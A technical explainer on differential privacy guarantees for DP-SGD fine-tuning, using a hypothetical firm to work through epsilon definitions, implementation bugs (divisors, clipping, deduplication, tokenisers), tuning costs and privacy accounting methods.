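| Data | What was trained | Sampling rates | Did crafted gradients exceed the add-or-remove ε? | Did crafted records exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images (CIFAR10) | Last layer of a pre-trained image model | 1, 0.25, 0.0625 | Yes | Yes, at high sampling rates |
| 5,000 film-review sentences (SST-2) | One layer on top of a pre-trained text model | 1, 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
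| 50,000 shopping records (Purchase100) | A small network from scratch | 0.25, 0.0625 | Yes | No |

These results are consistent with the theorems, because the add-or-remove ε does not limit an attacker who is choosing between two possible contents of a record, and the measurements stayed within the replace-one ε. The results show that an attacker guessing a label or an attribute can exceed the limit that the add-or-remove ε suggests in practice, at least when the attacker can plant a record.

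There is less evidence for a run like the firm's. Its sampling rate of 0.01 is well below the lowest one tested, and the attacks weakened as the rate fell. The measurement may explain some of that drop, since the estimates at low rates were still rising after 2,500 runs. Pradhan and colleagues also trained classifiers with 384 to about 90,000 weights, whereas the firm is training a text generator with 10 million. For the firm, the case for the larger number therefore rests on the mathematics.

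The firm should report both figures. The add-or-remove ε of 2 lets readers compare the model with most published ones, but the replace-one ε of about 3 matters to the customer who complained on the forum. If an attacker starts out thinking that debt and kettle are equally likely, an ε of 2 would cap the attacker's confidence at about 88%, while an ε of 3 caps it at about 95%, apart from the small allowance for δ.

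### When the size of the noise gives away the size of the dataset

DP-SGD's division by the batch size counts as post-processing only if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues point out that many implementations calculate the divisor from the data. Lebeda and colleagues had noticed the problem earlier but did not analyse it in full.

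The original algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, Nq, so the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σC/(Nq). Removing one record lowers N by one and raises this standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/N. An attacker can therefore learn something from the size of the noise, even if the removed record had no effect on the sum.

Consider one coordinate that contains only noise. The average privacy loss between two normal distributions centred at 0, whose standard deviations differ by a factor of 1 + r, is

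((1 + r)² − 1)/2 − ln(1 + r) ≈ r².

For small r, the terms in r cancel and only r² remains. Each of the n trained parameters receives its own noise, and the losses add up, so one step has a divergence of about n/N².

For the firm, n is 10 million and N is 100,000, so the average privacy loss is 0.001 per step and 1 over 1,000 steps. A Gaussian mechanism has an average privacy loss of μ²/2, so a total of 1 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.4. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the divisor alone gives an ε of a little over 7, although the run's stated ε is 2.

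This calculation assumes that the attacker can separate the noise from the gradients. An attacker who knows the other records and sees every version of the model can do this even without knowing which records were in each batch. The attacker computes all 100,000 clipped gradients, which together span at most 100,000 of the 10 million dimensions. The update is pure noise in the remaining dimensions.

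A weaker attacker who sees only the final LoRA matrices learns much less. If the updates simply add up, this attacker gets about one measurement of the noise instead of 1,000, and the divergence falls back to about 0.001. Adam, a common optimiser for LoRA, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the divisor almost cancels out of the weights.

The problem is worse when the unit of privacy is a person. If the firm protected its 5,000 customers instead of its messages and divided by the expected number of customers in a batch, the divergence would be 0.4 per step, 400 times as large.

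### Other divisors

Some code divides the noisy sum by the number of records actually drawn. With 10 million parameters, the scale of the noise then reveals this number almost exactly. The size of a Poisson batch of about 1,000 varies by about 31 records from step to step, which would hide one extra record if the size were unknown. Once the exact size is known, the batches might as well have a fixed size. Lebeda and colleagues showed that in the worst case a record can then shift the sum by 2C instead of C, because its presence also pushes another record out. The trainer would need twice the noise for the same guarantee.

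Other code rounds Nq down to a whole number. For most datasets this removes the problem, because N and N − 1 give the same divisor. When the divisors differ, the noise scale changes by a much larger fraction than it would without rounding. The firm's numbers are such a case, because 100,000 × 0.01 is 1,000 but 99,999 × 0.01 rounds down to 999. The noise scale differs by 0.1%, which gives a divergence of about 10 in a single step. From one noisy gradient, an attacker could tell the two datasets apart with an error rate of about 1%.

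### The audits and the review of Opacus

Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods for private image classification and image generation. Their attacker rescales the output twice, assuming a different one of two datasets each time, and tests which version looks more like standard normal noise. The datasets had four and five records, the noise multiplier was 10, and each result came from 10,000 trials. All four methods leaked more than the standard guarantee allows.

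With so few records, dividing by five instead of four shrinks the noise by a fifth, which is easy to detect across more than 20,000 parameters. Wang and colleagues chose tiny datasets because their attack takes too much computation on large ones, and heavy noise because it makes the contrast with the standard guarantee clearer. They also rebuilt three of the four methods on an Opacus version that matched the published descriptions, since the original code used versions with different divisors.

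For larger datasets they offer theory instead of attacks. With MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the guarantee they could derive for methods that divide by Nq was still noticeably weaker than the standard one, while the guarantee for the method that divides by the actual batch size stayed close to it. The n/N² estimate is consistent with the weaker guarantee. For their model with about 1.5 million parameters, it gives 0.0004 per step, far more than a step with such heavy noise ordinarily leaks.

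Their review of the Opacus code covers versions 0.9.0 to 1.5.4 and looks at the default setting, which averages the gradients.

| Opacus version | Divisor with Poisson sampling |
|---|---|
| 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 | Actual batch size |
| 0.14.0 and 0.15.0 | Nq |
| 1.0.0 to 1.5.4 | Nq rounded down |

The paper is inconsistent about which version introduced the rounding. According to its introduction, versions up to 1.4 divide by Nq and only 1.5 rounds down, but its version table and its description of the audited code both put the rounding in 1.0. Developers can check the code of their own version.

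*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit, found a symptom of the rounding when it measured a leakage of about 2.5 on a small dataset for which the Opacus accountant gave about 1.2. On large datasets, it found the accountant's figure tight. Wang and colleagues reply that the figure need not be tight for every large dataset. In their example, the two datasets have 140,199 and 140,200 records and q = 0.005, so the divisor changes from 700 to 701. Their bound for 200 steps is weaker than the accountant's.

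### Why the division can be harmless

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues treat the divisor as part of the learning rate. Dividing by 1,000 and using a learning rate of 0.1 has the same effect as not dividing and using 0.0001. Like a learning rate, a divisor fixed in advance does not leak data. They apply this reasoning to the expected batch size, not to the number of records actually drawn.

The argument works whenever both neighbouring datasets have the same divisor. Under zero-out and replace-one, a divisor of Nq is always the same for both datasets because N does not change. Under add-or-remove, the divisor is the same if the developer chooses a constant without looking at N. Wang and colleagues accept this principle, since their theorem for the rounded divisor gives the standard guarantee whenever the two divisors are equal.

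The disagreement is about what an add-or-remove claim guarantees. The standard proof covers the noisy sum, but a developer who divides that sum by a number calculated from the dataset size N releases more than the sum. Wang and colleagues are right that the stated ε then lacks a proof. They also acknowledge that a missing proof for one step does not by itself show that the ε for a whole run is too low.

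The practical harm to the firm's customers is small. The noise scale reveals how many messages the firm trained on, which helps only an attacker who already knows the other 99,999 and is unsure whether the last one was included. The firm's own documentation may state the same number. The firm can still fix this easily, either by dividing by exactly 1,000 regardless of dataset size, or by setting Opacus to sum the gradients instead of averaging them and adjusting the learning rate.

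### What to say about the number of records

Besides the divisor, developers often set q to the batch size divided by N, and choose the number of steps to give a certain number of passes over the data. The accountant treats both q and the number of steps as fixed across neighbouring datasets. Lebeda and colleagues state that they treat the sample size and the expected batch size as public. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) follows the stricter reading of add-or-remove, in which the size of the dataset must stay private.

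A claim must say whether N, the number of messages, is public. If it is, the accurate name for the relation is zero-out, and the firm can write: "Our values of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ are for a comparison between our dataset and one in which a blank replaces one message. We treat the number of messages as public. For an attacker who knows that a message is in the data and wants to learn its content, ε is about 3."

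Publishing N is riskier if the firm retrains every month. If N rises from 100,000 to 100,001 between two runs, and only one customer could have written in that time, anyone who sees both totals can tell that the customer did, much as in Steinke's example of the employer's cancer count.

A firm that wants to keep N private has to set q, the number of steps and the divisor to constants that don't depend on the exact count. It should not publish a rounded count, because one message can tip the count over a rounding boundary, as with the Opacus divisor. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the count works better. This release has μ = 0.01, and the training run has a μ of about 0.4. Since the squares of μ add up, the total rises only to about 0.4001.

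## Checking that the whole procedure is covered

The privacy accountant computes the firm's ε = 2 mainly from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. That figure holds only if the list of training records was fixed beforehand, each record affects the model only through its own clipped gradient, and nothing done later uses the messages again.

One way to check that the proof covers the whole procedure is to imagine deleting one message from the firm's archive and rerunning the whole project with the same random numbers. If every noisy gradient comes out as before but anything else changes, such as the vocabulary, another message's gradient or the chosen learning rate, the message has influenced the result in a way the proof doesn't cover.

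*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* turns this thought experiment into a debugging tool. The tool runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every noise-adding step. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset, plays back the recorded outputs and looks for differences in the parts that should not depend on the data. It also measures the distance between the two runs' inputs to each noise-adding step and compares it with the sensitivity declared in the code. An audit of 12 open-source libraries with this approach found 13 violations.

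### Preparing the text

Some data preparation does not affect the privacy guarantee. If the firm deletes card numbers with a fixed pattern and cuts every message at 512 tokens, removing one message from the archive still removes one record from the training list. But if the treatment of one message depends on the others, removing a message can also change other records, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

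A tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is a common example. Developers usually build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Suppose the firm builds a tokeniser from its messages, and an unusual surname gets its own token by a margin of one occurrence. Without one customer's message, that token would not exist. Because the procedure has no randomness, an attacker who knows the other messages can tell with certainty whether that message was included, so no finite ε is valid for this step unless δ is 1.

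Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's tokenisers contain a Reddit user's name as a token. They built attacks that infer whether a whole dataset was used to train a tokeniser. Against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the best attack ranked a dataset from the training text above an outside one 77% of the time, and larger vocabularies leaked more. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, trace the leak to tokens that are rare elsewhere but frequent in the dataset under test. They tried several defences, including dropping low-count tokens, randomising the order of merges and capping each website's contribution, but at the vocabulary sizes that companies use, an attacker who knew about the defence still did better than chance. These attacks detect whole datasets, so they are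 only indirect evidence about whether a tokeniser leaks a single message.

The firm can avoid the problem by keeping the base model's tokeniser, which none of its messages influenced. A team that needs a specialised vocabulary can build one privately. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) describes a medical model whose developers counted words, added Gaussian noise to the counts and built the vocabulary from the result. Building a vocabulary this way uses up privacy budget. For text held on many devices, *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) warns that the usual algorithms for finding frequent strings need a large, separate budget.

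A privacy guarantee may not cover the tokeniser, even if the model was trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* describes its tokeniser, which the model shares with Gemini, as non-private. The ε of 2.0 therefore doesn't cover whatever the vocabulary reveals about the text used to build it.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication can make the stated ε far too low, even though removing repeated text can reduce memorisation. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, added 256 altered copies of one image to a training set. The software treated each copy as a duplicate of the original, but did not treat the copies as duplicates of each other. Deduplication therefore removed the copies only if the original was in the data, so two datasets that differed in one record before deduplication differed in 256 afterwards.

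| ε from the accountant | Lowest ε consistent with the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

DP-SGD itself worked correctly. Its guarantee applied to the deduplicated list, while the person in the original image cares about the list before deduplication.

This attack requires the attacker to add records, which is easy at a support desk because anyone can send messages. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for text, where developers often delete any long string that occurs more than once. An attacker who knows the template of a medical form could plant strings that survive or disappear depending on which condition the patient entered.

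They still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in is riskier in practice. The firm can do this safely by removing only messages that match character for character and keeping one copy of each. Deleting one message from the archive then changes the training list by at most one record. If the privacy unit is the customer, the firm can also remove near-duplicates within each customer's own messages, because doing so doesn't affect other customers' messages.

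*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) compares the general repairs. Group privacy always works, but the group may be as large as the dataset. Public data works if the developer has suitable data. Making the preparation private can use more of the privacy budget than the training. The paper's own approach keeps the ordinary preparation and proves a limit on the extra privacy loss, based on how many records one record can alter and by how much. The extra privacy loss is often small, but the analysis treats records as points in space and needs a smooth loss function, so the firm can't apply it directly to text.

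Filters and length limits raise the same issue when the developer sets them by looking at the data. If the firm cuts messages at the 95th-percentile length, one message can move the limit from 412 to 413 tokens, which alters thousands of other records. An attacker would learn little from this, but the proof no longer applies. Choosing the limit before looking at the data solves the problem. Phrases such as "after deduplication", "we removed outliers" or "we set the maximum length to cover 95% of the data" should prompt a reader to ask at which step the guarantee begins.

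### Clipping in the wrong place

Mistakes inside the training loop can do more damage. In the firm's run, with C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate. This noise is enough if clipping stops any one message from moving the average by more than 0.001.

If the code clips only the average, one message can change the clipped average by up to 2, which is 2,000 times the standard deviation of the noise. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested code with this fault and a claimed ε of 1.27, and found the protection completely broken.

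A less obvious version comes from the ordinary loss function, which averages over the batch. Each message's gradient is then already divided by 1,000 before the clipping step. A gradient of length 5 arrives as 0.005, far below the clipping norm of 1, so clipping doesn't change it. If the code still adds noise of 0.001, the message shifts the result by five times the noise. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) compares the correct formula, which divides the sum of clipped gradients by the batch size, with the faulty one, which clips gradients already divided by the batch size.

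Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found this error in the code for a new training method that clips signals inside each layer. Its developers had claimed 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a 30-fold improvement over earlier methods. An audit of 200,000 trained models showed that ε was above 2.79. The noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. *Debugging Differential Privacy* also describes a quick check that the faulty code failed. The length of the batch's summed gradient must never exceed the number of records times the sensitivity declared in the code.

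To save memory, some software splits a batch into small groups, called microbatches, and clips each group's average. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that one record can then reverse the direction of its group's average, so the sensitivity is 2C instead of C. Code that still scales the noise to C adds only half the noise it needs, which *DP-Auditorium* (2023) lists as a frequent error. For the firm, this error would mean an effective σ of about 0.5 and, by a rough estimate, an ε of about 15 instead of 2. Correct code doubles the noise, which reduces accuracy.

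Gradient accumulation also splits the batch, but it can be exact. The code clips each record's gradient, sums the clipped gradients over all the parts and adds the noise once. Alternatively, each part can carry a share of the noise, as in VaultGemma's training, which used 64 parts per step. Variances add, so each of the 64 parts needs an eighth of the total standard deviation. Giving each part a 64th would produce only an eighth of the intended noise. Adding the full noise to every part would be safe for privacy but would make the total noise eight times too large. *DP-NMT* (Igamberdiev, Vu and colleagues, 2024) warns against any extra normalisation before the noise is added, because it may change the sensitivity.

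### Steps that mix records

Clipping each record's gradient is not enough to bound that record's influence if the gradient depends on other records. Batch normalisation rescales each input using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so removing one record changes every other record's gradient. Opacus blocks training of models that contain batch normalisation layers. Language models mostly use layer normalisation, which normalises each record separately and so needs no change.

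Training code for language models often averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, so adding one message shrinks the gradients of all the others. Suppose the firm's batch has 1,000 messages and 100,000 tokens, and somebody adds a message of 500 tokens. The other gradients each shrink by about 0.5%. If they point in the same direction and are just under the clipping norm C, their sum shrinks by about 5C. The new message's own gradient can change the sum by up to another C, but the noise is scaled to hide a total change of only C.

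Dividing each message's loss by that message's own number of tokens fixes this. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend the same step for a different reason, because long texts otherwise have large gradients, which makes a good clipping norm hard to find. They also point out that the training code must add noise to every trained weight, including those whose gradient is zero. If a model trains a separate row of weights for each token and the code adds no noise to unused rows, an unchanged row reveals that no message contained that token.

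Adaptive clipping changes C during training based on the gradients. If the code sets C to the median gradient length in the batch, then C is computed from private data, and an attacker can infer it from the size of the noise, which is proportional to C. A private version adjusts C using a noisy count of the gradients shorter than the current C, and the accountant includes that count. Ponomareva and colleagues report that a well-tuned fixed C usually does as well, but tuning C also adds to the privacy loss.

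### Choosing a version and stopping early

The firm could publish every saved version without increasing the privacy loss, but choosing the best by its score on private messages is a new use of data. If the firm scores the versions on 2,000 messages that it kept out of training, the training messages lose no protection, because they affect the choice only through versions that the ε of 2 already covers. But that ε does not apply to the 2,000 scoring messages, because the firm added no noise to protect their senders.

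The firm can either decide in advance to publish the version from step 1,000 or score the versions on invented conversations. It can also add noise to the comparison. The number of held-back messages on which one version beats another changes by at most 1 if somebody removes a message, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 gives μ = 0.05 per comparison. This noise adds an error of about one percentage point to the result.

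Early stopping does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the decision to stop uses only the noisy gradients or public data. Ponomareva and colleagues advise fixing the maximum number of steps first, setting the noise for that number, and then stopping early if it helps. The ε calculated for the maximum number of steps remains valid.

### Tuning

Before the final run, developers normally try different learning rates, clipping norms and other settings (hyperparameters). Publishing even the chosen learning rate can leak information about the training data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, trained a simple classifier without noise on 40 points and tuned one setting, then repeated this with eight outliers added. The best value was about 8 with the outliers, but without them raising the setting only reduced accuracy. Someone who saw the chosen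 value could therefore infer whether the data included the outliers.

Training every trial privately helps, but publishing the best of many private runs can still cause a much larger privacy loss than publishing one run. Suppose one unusual message makes training unstable, raising the chance that a run ends with a low score from a quarter to a half. If a run reveals only whether its score was low or high, the probability of either result with and without the message differs by a factor of at most 2, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

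Now suppose the firm makes ten runs and publishes the best score. That score is low only if all ten are low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 with the message and about 1 in a million without it. An attacker who sees a low best score therefore has 1,024-to-1 evidence that the message was there, and ε has grown tenfold to 6.9. A low best score is rare, but far more likely than any reasonable δ allows. Papernot and Steinke show more generally that, for some mechanisms, publishing the best of m runs raises the privacy loss from ε to mε.

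Most of this extra privacy loss disappears if the firm draws the number of runs at random and keeps it secret. If the number follows a geometric distribution with a mean of ten, a low best score may mean that there was only one run. The probability of a low best score is 9.1% with the message and 3.2% without it, a factor of only 2.8.

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, proved that with this distribution the best of any number of ε-private runs is at most 3ε-private. They concluded that tuning can be made private "essentially for free". Papernot and Steinke reduced 3ε to 2ε with another distribution and extended the results to Rényi DP, so they can be used for DP-SGD. But they warn that doubling or tripling ε may be prohibitive. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the true privacy loss almost reaches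 the general bound, so no theorem that covers every mechanism can give a much better one.

The table shows how much choosing the best of ten runs would weaken the firm's privacy guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁶, if each run used the same noise. These rough estimates treat a run as a single Gaussian release with μ of about 0.4 and leave out any privacy loss from scoring the runs.

| How the firm accounts for tuning | ε | Condition |
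|---|---|---|
| Uses default settings or tunes on public data | 2 | The defaults or the data must suit the task |
| Random number of runs, ten on average | A little over 3 | Only the best run is published |
| Adds up the privacy loss of all ten runs with an accountant | About 7 | None |
| Adds up the ten εs | 20, with δ = 10⁻⁵ | None |

The second row has further conditions that the table omits. The firm must draw each run's settings at random from a list fixed beforehand, which rules out the many automatic search tools that choose settings based on earlier results. The scores must come from separate data or have their own privacy budget. The number of runs is also random, and with the distribution that gives 2ε and a mean of ten, there is a 27% chance of making only one run. Papernot and Steinke found this a practical obstacle and got better results from the Poisson distribution when the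 budget was moderate.

Accounting for all the runs removes these restrictions, except that the scores must still come from separate data or have their own privacy budget. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites a finding by Mohapatra and colleagues that, for a reasonable number of candidates, this accounting often gives a lower ε than Liu and Talwar's method. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest tuning with small batches, which use less of the budget. They also note that halving the clipping norm while doubling the learning rate often changes almost nothing, so searching over every combination of the two is of little use.

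### When a claim may leave tuning out

Most papers do none of this. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* describes the privacy cost of tuning as "often totally ignored". Papernot and Steinke describe a common practice of tuning without privacy, then making a final run with DP-SGD and reporting only that run's ε. The same problem occurs with large models. VaultGemma's developers made seven runs with different learning rates for each configuration they studied, and their report gives no ε for those runs.

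The defence of leaving the choice of settings out of the privacy claim is that the claim covers one stated run, and the theorem for that run holds whatever the settings were. Settings can also reveal only a little about the training data, and the demonstration of leakage with outliers needed a tiny dataset and training without noise. Ponomareva and colleagues regard private training of the final model as most important. They add that nobody could calculate the privacy loss from a hunch that an engineer has formed over years of working with the same data.

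This defence is valid, but it changes what the guarantee compares. For a customer whose message helped to choose the learning rate, the ε = 2 guarantee compares the actual run with one that leaves out the message but uses the same learning rate. The customer would want to compare the actual run with what would have happened if the firm had never had the message.

Leaving tuning out is fair when the settings came from public data, defaults or a project with other data, because the two comparisons are then the same. It is also defensible when the trials were private and the developer states next to ε that the figure excludes them. It is misleading when the developer ran many trials without noise on the same messages and then describes the model as private without qualification. It is also unfair to competitors when a paper compares two methods at the same ε after tuning one much more than the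 other. Ponomareva and colleagues and Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting one figure for the final run and another that includes tuning, and the firm has no good reason to report less.

### Noise on a real computer

The proof uses ideal Gaussian noise, but computers store numbers with limited precision. With careless code, some exact outputs can occur for one dataset and never for its neighbour, so seeing one of them reveals which of the two was used. The noise also needs a random number generator whose future output nobody can predict. Opacus has a "secure mode" that addresses both problems, and the firm should say whether it was on.

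Ordinary programming mistakes with random numbers are at least as worrying. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* reports that an official example for JAX, a Google machine-learning library, used the same random seed for different groups of weights. Two groups of the same shape therefore received identical noise, and subtracting one group from the other cancelled the noise.

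### What the firm's ε covers

Suppose the firm first removed near-duplicates, then made nine private trial runs before the final one, all on the same messages and with the same noise. It compared the trial runs on 2,000 held-out messages.

| Use of the messages | Covered by ε = 2? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting card numbers and cutting messages at 512 tokens | Yes, because the rules were fixed and treat each message separately | State the rules |
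| Tokeniser | No messages used | Name the base model's tokeniser |
| Removing near-duplicates | No | Remove only exact copies, keep one of each, and retrain |
| Final run, with each message clipped separately | Yes | Publish the training code |
| Publishing the version from step 1,000 | Yes, because the firm chose the step in advance | State the rule |
| Nine trial runs | No | Report an ε of about 7 for all ten runs |
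| Comparing trials on 2,000 held-back messages | No | Use invented conversations, or add noise to the scores |
| Engineers' impressions from reading messages | No | Say so, since nobody can put a number on it |

The firm can address most of these gaps by disclosing them, but not the near-duplicates. Until it retrains, its ε of 2 applies to a record in the deduplicated list, and it has no proven ε for a message in the archive.

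## Calculating ε from the training run

The firm's ε of 2 covers little beyond its final training run, and even there it depends on how ε is calculated. A privacy accountant computes ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps k and a chosen δ. With the firm's values of σ ≈ 1, q = 0.01, k = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the result can range from 1.8 to more than 1,000, depending on the accounting method. The firm faces a bigger danger if its code does not form batches the way the accountant assumes, because the ε it can prove may then be about 19.

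### Why random batches lower ε

If a message were certain to be in a batch, the attacker would face the usual test between two bell curves, here centred at 0 and 1 in units of the clipping norm. Under Poisson sampling the message is in the batch only 1% of the time. The second curve becomes a mixture, 99% of it centred at 0 and 1% at 1, which is hard to tell from the first. For an attacker who sees the number x, the privacy loss is

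ln(1 − q + q · e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²))).

At x = 1 the privacy loss is 0.0065, compared with 0.5 for a message that was certain to be in the batch. Large losses are still possible, such as 1.2 at x = 6, but the noise almost never produces an x that large.

In general, a single step that is (ε, δ)-private for the records in its batch is (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)-private for the whole dataset. When ε is small, this roughly multiplies ε by q. At q = 0.01, a step with ε = 1 drops to about 0.017.

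### Adding up a thousand steps

Simply adding up the εs and δs of the steps does badly here. To keep the total δ below 10⁻⁶, the firm has to give each step an ε of about 1.2, and a thousand steps come to about 1,200. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, uses the fact that the evidence from different steps partly cancels out. For k steps with privacy parameter ε₀ each, and a small extra allowance δ′, it gives

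ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1).

The first term grows only with the square root of k, so the theorem helps a lot when ε₀ is small. For the firm, the second term alone is about 2,900, more than the total from plain addition. Both methods assume that every step leaks 1.2, but fewer than one step in a hundred million in the firm's run leaks that much.

Abadi and colleagues got round this in 2016 with the moments accountant, which keeps track of averages of the privacy loss instead of its extremes. Rényi DP, which Mironov defined a year later, uses the same quantity in a tidier form. For a whole number α greater than 1 and Poisson sampling, one step costs

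ρ(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ C(α, j) · (1 − q)^(α−j) · q^j · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)),

where the sum runs over j from 0 to α and C(α, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from α. These costs simply add up over the steps. The accountant then converts the total into

ε = k · ρ(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

and keeps the α that gives the smallest result. For the firm with σ exactly 1, ρ(8) is 0.000894. A thousand steps cost 0.89, the conversion adds 13.8/7 = 1.97, and ε is about 2.9. Orders 7 and 9 give 3.0 and 3.5. A sharper conversion formula, which current software uses, lowers the answer to about 2.4.

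The moments accountant gives a much smaller ε than advanced composition, even where advanced composition works reasonably well. For σ = 4, q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues reported ε ≈ 1.26 with the moments accountant and 9.34 with advanced composition.

Converting a Rényi DP guarantee to (ε, δ) still loses some tightness, because a set of averages does not determine the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Numerical accountants avoid this conversion by dividing the privacy loss distribution of one step into fine bins, combining it with itself k times by a fast Fourier transform, and computing δ for any ε from the result. Rounding every loss up gives a valid upper bound and rounding every loss down gives a lower bound, so the user can see how large the numerical error is. The PLD (privacy loss distribution) entries in the reporting statements above use this method.

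Central-limit approximations are the quickest of all. A sum of many small losses looks roughly normal, so Dong and colleagues' Gaussian parameter for the whole run is approximately

μ = q · √(k · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the firm, μ is 0.41 and ε is about 1.8. This ε is too small, since a numerical accountant gives about 2.1. The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution, but δ depends on events that happen about once in a million runs, where rare large losses dominate.

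The error can be much worse when batches are small and σ is low. The Rényi and numerical figures in the second column below are upper bounds that Chua and colleagues computed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*.

| Method | The firm: σ = 1, q = 0.01, 1,000 steps | σ = 0.5, q = 0.0001, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi DP | 2.4 | 3.43 |
| Numerical (PLD) | 2.1 | 1.96 |
| Central limit | 1.8 | 0.28 |

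All figures are for δ = 10⁻⁶. A developer should use a numerical accountant where one exists for the procedure. Rényi DP is a safe second choice because it can only overstate ε. Nobody should publish a central-limit figure as a guarantee.

The table also shows that the firm's σ must have been slightly above 1, since σ = 1 gives 2.1 and not 2.

### A rule of thumb

For planning a run, a simple formula is often enough:

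ε ≈ A · q√k/σ + B · k · q²/σ².

The estimate ε ≈ Aμ + Bμ² comes from treating the run as a single Gaussian release with μ ≈ q√k/σ. A depends on δ and is roughly √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and B is about one half. For the firm's run, μ is about 0.316, so ε ≈ 1.66 + 0.05, or about 1.7.

Training four times as long doubles ε if the first term dominates. Under the same formula, larger batches allow less noise in the average gradient for the same ε. If the firm quadrupled its batches to 4,000 messages and kept ten passes over the data, it would take 250 steps and could double σ to 2 without changing ε. The noise in the average gradient would then be half as large, 2/4,000 instead of 1/1,000.

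The rule breaks down once σ falls much below 1, because e^(1/σ²) − 1 then grows far faster than 1/σ². At σ = 0.5 the rule gives 3.5 for the firm, but the true figure is about 15. Lebeda and colleagues plotted the σ required for a target ε against the sampling rate q. As q decreases, the required σ falls in proportion until it is slightly below 1, then hardly falls any further. Many fine-tuning runs are close to that point, where a small mistake about the noise or the sampling changes ε by a lot.

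### Shuffled batches with a Poisson ε

Almost all training software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size, but almost all accountants for DP-SGD assume independent draws. The mismatch is as old as DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues wrote in their 2016 paper that they built batches by permuting and partitioning the examples for efficiency, but assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis".

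There were practical reasons for not using Poisson sampling. Picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow. Independent draws also produce batches of varying size, which force some compilers to rebuild the program, and Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed shape. Opacus was one of the few main libraries to offer Poisson sampling, and Igamberdiev and colleagues found that even some of its tutorials used fixed batches. They add that papers often omit the sampling method, and that if a paper counts training in "epochs" without further comment, the data was probably shuffled.

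Chua and colleagues showed in 2024 that the mismatch can make a large difference, which people who knew about it had hoped it would not. Suppose that, along one direction, the target message has a gradient of +1 and every other message has a gradient of −1. With shuffling and batches of 1,000, the gradients sum to −1,000 in every batch without the target. The batch with the target sums to −998, or −999 if a blank has replaced the target. One batch therefore stands out whether or not the target is in the data, so the attacker learns which batch to examine.

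Under Poisson sampling, an attacker gets no such hint. Even an attacker who knows which other messages entered each batch can only subtract their gradients, which leaves noise, plus the target's gradient in about ten unmarked batches.

Chua and colleagues used this example to derive a lower bound on ε for shuffling. Their results below are for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶.

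| σ | Poisson ε, at most | Shuffled ε, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.994 |
| 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, training in a fixed order without any shuffling has an ε of 10.997, so shuffling gains almost nothing.

Poisson sampling can also give a weaker guarantee than shuffling. Chua and colleagues prove that for any σ and any number of steps above one, Poisson sampling needs a larger δ than even a fixed order does once ε is large enough. A message may by chance enter many batches in one pass under Poisson sampling, while shuffling uses it exactly once. A developer who needs only a large-ε guarantee may therefore be better off with shuffling, though most claims for fine-tuned models use smaller values.

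### The ε without credit for sampling

Nobody has a tight upper bound for shuffling. The known theorems on it often give nothing better than the figure for a fixed order. But Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling is never worse than a fixed order, so the figure for a fixed order is always a valid guarantee, and it is easy to work out by hand. Each message enters one batch per pass, each of those batches has μ = 1/σ, and the squares of μ add up. E passes therefore give

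μ = √E/σ.

For ten passes with σ = 1, μ is √10, or 3.16. Putting this into the Gaussian formula with ε = 19.4 gives

δ = Φ(−4.554) − e^19.4 · Φ(−7.716) = 0.0000026 − 0.0000016 = 0.0000010.

So the firm's ε without credit for sampling is 19.4, against 2.1 with it.

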